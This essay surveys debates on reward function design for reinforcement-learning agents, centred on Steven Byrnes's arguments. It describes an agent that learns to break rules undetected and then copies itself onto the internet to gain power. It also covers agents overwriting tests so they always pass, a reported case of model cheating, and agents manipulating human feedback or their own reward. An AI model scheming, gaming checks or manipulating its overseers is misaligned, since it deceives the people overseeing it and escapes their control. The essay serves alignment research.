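In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what is visible from outside, such as the agent's actions or the state of the world. He thinks nearly every reward function in the technical literature is behaviorist, and that all behaviorist reward functions will eventually lead a capable agent to scheme. A scheming agent pretends to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control. In his example, an AI in a laboratory begins by breaking small rules in ways it could plausibly deny. Nobody notices, so it learns that breaking rules unnoticed is generally good. Eventually it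 copies itself onto the internet and starts gathering money and power.

The last step of this story is harder to accept than the early ones. An agent that has learned to get away with small lies may not generalise to seizing power, just as a child who steals biscuits doesn't usually go on to rob banks. Punishing the lies that are caught might also teach the agent a broader dislike of lying. Byrnes expects further training to gradually remove this dislike, because each undetected lie that is rewarded teaches the agent that this sort of lie is fine. How much of the dislike is lost presumably depends on how often the agent lies undetected while it is still learning.

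### Reward hacking and refined sugar

Sweetness was a good sign of energy in food for most of human evolution, and people still find it rewarding now that they can buy refined sugar. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* compares this to reward hacking in AI, in which an agent gets a high reward without doing what its designer intended. In the standard example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent in a boat-racing game scored higher by going round in circles and collecting power-ups than by trying to win the race.

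The preprint also describes caribou that time their migration by the length of the day, while the plants they eat grow according to temperature. Climate change has put the two out of step, but the caribou still migrate by day length. Their rule fails because the environment changed, not because they found a way to exploit it. Sugar is closer to the boat race, because people learned to refine it and now make foods designed to trigger the innate reward. AI designers have to worry about both problems, but a more capable agent will be better at finding exploits.

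Computer programming offers many opportunities for this. Byrnes gives the example in *Reward Function Design* of an AI that gets points when its code passes a set of tests, and may be able to replace the tests with a line that always reports success. In a comment on his 2025 post *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he guessed that the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model came from a minor fault in its training, which AI companies would soon correct without any new ideas. But in June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model. His guess about the cause may still be right, but the correction seems to be taking longer than he expected.

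It is hard to find a stand-in for the designer's goal that an agent can safely maximise. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) uses the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose its owner values a clean attic at 3 and each of the other rooms at 1, but the reward function leaves out the attic. If the robot has time for either the attic or the other two rooms, it will clean the bedroom and kitchen, because they earn a reward of 2 and the attic earns 0. The owner then gets a value of 2 instead of 3.

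The paper concludes that a stand-in has to meet demanding standards before it is safe to maximise. It suggests using learned reward functions to help with training rather than as a full specification of the goal. But its definition of safety is strict, and it says that a stand-in that fails the test might still be safe if the agent pursues it only to a limited extent.

### Rewards that depend on beliefs

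Byrnes thinks human social drives partly avoid the problem of undetected lies, because they respond to what a person believes as well as to what their senses detect. If someone sees a big spider and then closes their eyes, an innate spider detector no longer has anything to respond to. If punishment came only from that detector, the person would gradually learn that a spider is harmless as long as they don't look at it. But if a learned predictor can also trigger the punishment, believing that a spider is nearby stays unpleasant.

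Byrnes makes the same point by imagining two offers from an all-powerful being. He would press a button that put a speck of dust in a distant alien's eye if this kept 100,000 people from catching HIV, but he wouldn't destroy a planet of happy aliens to get his spouse a small bubble tea, even if nobody would ever find out. In his view, the secrecy makes little difference because the reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are suffering.

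Computing a reward based on an AI's beliefs would require reading those beliefs from inside its learned network. That requires interpretability, the study of what the patterns inside a network represent. The reward would depend on learned concepts, which can be wrong, and the AI may have reason to keep them wrong. People do something similar when they avoid thinking about someone's suffering because the thought is unpleasant. An AI rewarded for believing people are happy might likewise avoid finding out that they aren't.

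The evaluator can also drift. Byrnes describes a trade-off between "over-sculpting" an agent's desires and "under-sculpting" them. If the desires keep adjusting to fit the reward, they will eventually fit its mistakes too. An agent whose reward includes human approval might learn to value approval it has obtained by threats. If the adjustment stops early, the agent may never learn to exploit those mistakes, but what it wants depends partly on what it happened to experience before then. It also has to apply its old concepts to situations that nobody prepared it for. Byrnes has no solution, but he thinks designers might pause only some kinds of learning in some situations, since stopping all learning after a fixed time would be too crude.

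An agent might also interfere with how its reward function is learned. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020) mentions an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. It gets an indirect reward when the user enters the right one, so it can increase its reward by telling the user the password. The paper distinguishes learning processes by how well they resist this. In the safest kind, the agent can't influence the process at all, so learning the reward is like gathering evidence about a settled fact. In a less strict kind, the agent can't bias the result in a direction it prefers. Both are hard to achieve when the evidence comes from people, because an agent can persuade or mislead them.

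### Sympathy and approval as rewards for AI

In 2026 Byrnes assessed what might happen if developers gave an AI two of the social rewards he thinks people have, Sympathy Reward (for other people's pleasure) and Approval Reward (for their good opinion). He assumed that somebody had already worked out how the human cortex learns and asked him what reward function to use with it. He expects this situation to end badly, probably with human extinction, and was looking for the least hopeless plan.

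An AI doesn't need every human social drive. In the formula reward = a × f × p, designers could fix f above zero, so that the AI treated everyone as a friend and never enjoyed anyone's misery. But in Byrnes's model, people read others' feelings using predictors trained on their own feelings, so an AI that never felt spite might be bad at recognising it.

Sympathy Reward alone could be disastrous, because an AI that only wants people to feel pleasure might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes Approval Reward would counteract this, because in people it leads to pride, respect for others' preferences and a wish to follow norms. He then considers three ways the combination could fail.

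One risk is that the AI might care about the wrong things. If its detectors miss people in some situations, it could treat them with the indifference most of us feel towards bacteria. If the detectors respond too readily, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Existing software can recognise faces and speech well enough to provide the detectors, but they only start the process of forming the AI's concerns. People extend their concern to bees or withdraw it from strangers partly because of what their friends think and what feels better. An AI's concern could shift for similar reasons.

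Another worry is that honesty may depend on some chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. An AI far more capable than the people around it might be able to plan a lie so well that it couldn't imagine being found out. If it mainly wanted admiration, it might also manipulate people into admiring it.

Against this, he notes that he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them when he is confident he is right, so he doesn't seem to be avoiding disapproval in general. He takes pride in being honest and cares about living up to that in private too. People can also care what a cartoon character would think of them, and they gain nothing by deceiving someone who doesn't exist. He tentatively concludes that this sort of pride can survive a large difference in power, but only if the agent's drives are set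 up right.

Byrnes cites human evidence on both sides of this question. People often behave worse when they have unchecked power over others. Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for decades, had great power and in Byrnes's view stayed fairly humble, but other people could always have acted against him. Nobody has had as much power over others as the AI in this scenario would, so we can't tell from human experience what would happen.

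One drive might still overwhelm the other. An AI that wanted everyone to feel bliss but also wanted to respect social norms could gradually change the norms until they favoured bliss. Byrnes replies that an AI with foresight could notice what it was doing and object to it. He adds that a very strong Sympathy Reward would dominate everything and a very weak one would do nothing, so some strength in between should influence the AI without dominating it. This is plausible, but a strength that worked at first might not keep working as the AI became more capable.

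An older proposal of his shows what a mixed motive might look like. An AI gives each plan one score for whether the world will end up with many paperclips and another for whether humans will remain in control throughout, then chooses a plan that does well on both. A plan to seize control, make paperclips and hand control back later could score well on paperclips but would fail on human control. How well this works depends on whether the AI's concept of human control still makes sense in situations unlike any it has learned from.

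Byrnes also considers how an AI could come to take pride in honesty. It might copy people whose approval it wants, but it would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because people react to how it comes across. He prefers to start from a dislike of being confused. He suspects that in people like him, an innate pleasure in understanding things grows into pride in telling the truth about them. He knows this is mostly introspection, and he wants to test his ideas about drives against research on why personalities differ.

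His favourite plan is to build an AI that wants to work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and then discuss the options with people. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse. In the comments on *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he says he has strong concerns that Approval Reward won't work on a general AI, though he has no proof that it can't.

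### Can people correct the reward as they go?

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, are more optimistic. In their 2025 chapter "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they expect the next generation of AI to learn mainly from its own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. For example, an agent helping someone get fitter might get its reward from that person's heart rate and sleep. The person's feedback would adjust which measurements counted, so people could correct a bad reward function before it did much harm.

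In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes agrees that future AI may work this way but strongly disagrees that its designers already know how to make it safe. If people's feedback is part of the reward, the agent can increase its reward by controlling that feedback. A reader objected that an agent couldn't force anyone to approve of it while its values were forming, and that clumsy attempts would bring negative feedback. This objection is reasonable for weak agents, but it assumes that an agent's values will stay the same once it is strong enough to force approval, and Silver and Sutton would need to show that those values do.

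Other researchers want the agent to work out what people value by watching what they do, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. In a cooperative version, the agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are, which gives it a reason to ask. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person would veto the plan whenever it was bad, asking first is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

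The incentive to ask shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. At 99.9%, acting alone is worth 9.98 and asking is worth 9.99, so a small delay could make asking worse than acting alone. Not asking is fine if the agent is right, but it could be confident and wrong. The approach also assumes that the agent gives some probability to the person's actual values, which is hard to guarantee.

Byrnes has several doubts about inverse reinforcement learning, though he says he isn't certain of them. A designer would again face the symbol grounding problem, because they would have to find which patterns in an AI's learned model represent a person or what that person wants. He also suspects the approach wouldn't be compatible with the algorithms he expects to produce general intelligence. He still thinks a field of reward function design should have room for inverse reinforcement learning, alongside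 curiosity and ideas nobody has thought of yet.

### Does an agent want its reward?

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, thinks much of this discussion wrongly assumes that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers. A reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action, and the agent need not come to want the reward itself. If an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin that is always on the right, it may learn to like coins, or it may just learn to go right. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner says this assumption led him to spend thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking that he now considers misdirected.

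Byrnes accepts much of this. In the kind of agent he describes, a learned value function evaluates plans before the agent acts, and the reward comes only afterwards. Many people avoid addictive drugs even though their innate reward circuits would respond strongly to them. Some also take medicines that block the reward from opioids or make drinking alcohol unpleasant, so that their reward matches their values.

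He and Turner draw different lessons from this. Turner's point is that an agent that doesn't automatically pursue its reward may not want to exploit a flaw it has never tried, which is reassuring. But such an agent's goals are also harder to predict from the reward function, and it might alter the reward function to protect goals its designers never intended. Turner's point is strongest for exploits that an agent avoids during training, just as someone who never takes heroin never learns how rewarding it is. It applies less to small lies, because an agent will probably tell some during training and find out whether they work.

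### A cortex without the old drives

Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and technology entrepreneur, divides the brain much as Byrnes does but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about risk. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he argues that the cortex learns a model of the world and has no goals of its own, while dangerous urges come from the "old brain". He concludes that an AI built like the cortex, without the old drives, should be safe.

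Byrnes objects that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. An AI that does useful work needs something to set its goals, and its safety depends on what that is. He also thinks Hawkins is wrong to credit the cortex with admirable motives, such as wanting to understand the universe, because these must ultimately come from innate drives too.

Hawkins has a point about systems that only predict. A network trained only to predict text has no reward to pursue, and it might be very useful. The difficulty is as much commercial as technical, because developers want systems that complete tasks, and rewarding success is an obvious way to train them. Leaving out drives like hunger and anger doesn't help much if the developer adds a drive to increase profits.

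### Does the argument apply to language models?

The most capable AI systems are language models, which learn a great deal about human values before they get any reward. Byrnes thinks aligning them is much easier than aligning the agents he worries about. He says his argument about scheming would apply equally well to future language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. In his comments on Silver and Sutton, he stresses that all three have in mind systems in which reward is much more central than in models like o3.

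This limits how much we can learn about current language models by comparing them with the brain. Language models are trained on millions of written descriptions of what people approve of, and a mouse's cortex has no equivalent starting point. One reader of Byrnes's post still thinks the comparison is useful, because predicting text gives a model many possible ways to behave, and reward then selects among them. The reader adds that most research on aligning language models examines the few reward schemes already in use rather than trying different ones.

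*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* points out that developers usually add human feedback after training a large network, whereas evolution gave animals many opposing drives that check one another. It suggests that AI may be hard to align because it lacks anything as elaborate. Adam Marblestone, in Asterisk, also expects some of the most relevant ideas about alignment to come from how the brain's steering system teaches the part that learns. But evolution selected animals' drives for reproduction, not for making them safe or useful to anyone else. More drives would also give an agent more evaluators to exploit, so the number of drives matters less than whether each one detects the right thing.

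Researchers could test part of Byrnes's argument on existing language models. They could train some copies of a model with penalties for lies that a checker detects, and other copies with penalties for internal signs that the model believes it is lying. They could then compare how often the two groups lie when the models have good reason to think nobody will check. If the second group lied less, that would support his case for rewards that depend on beliefs. If the second group instead learned to hide those signs, the internal detector would have the same weakness as the external checker.
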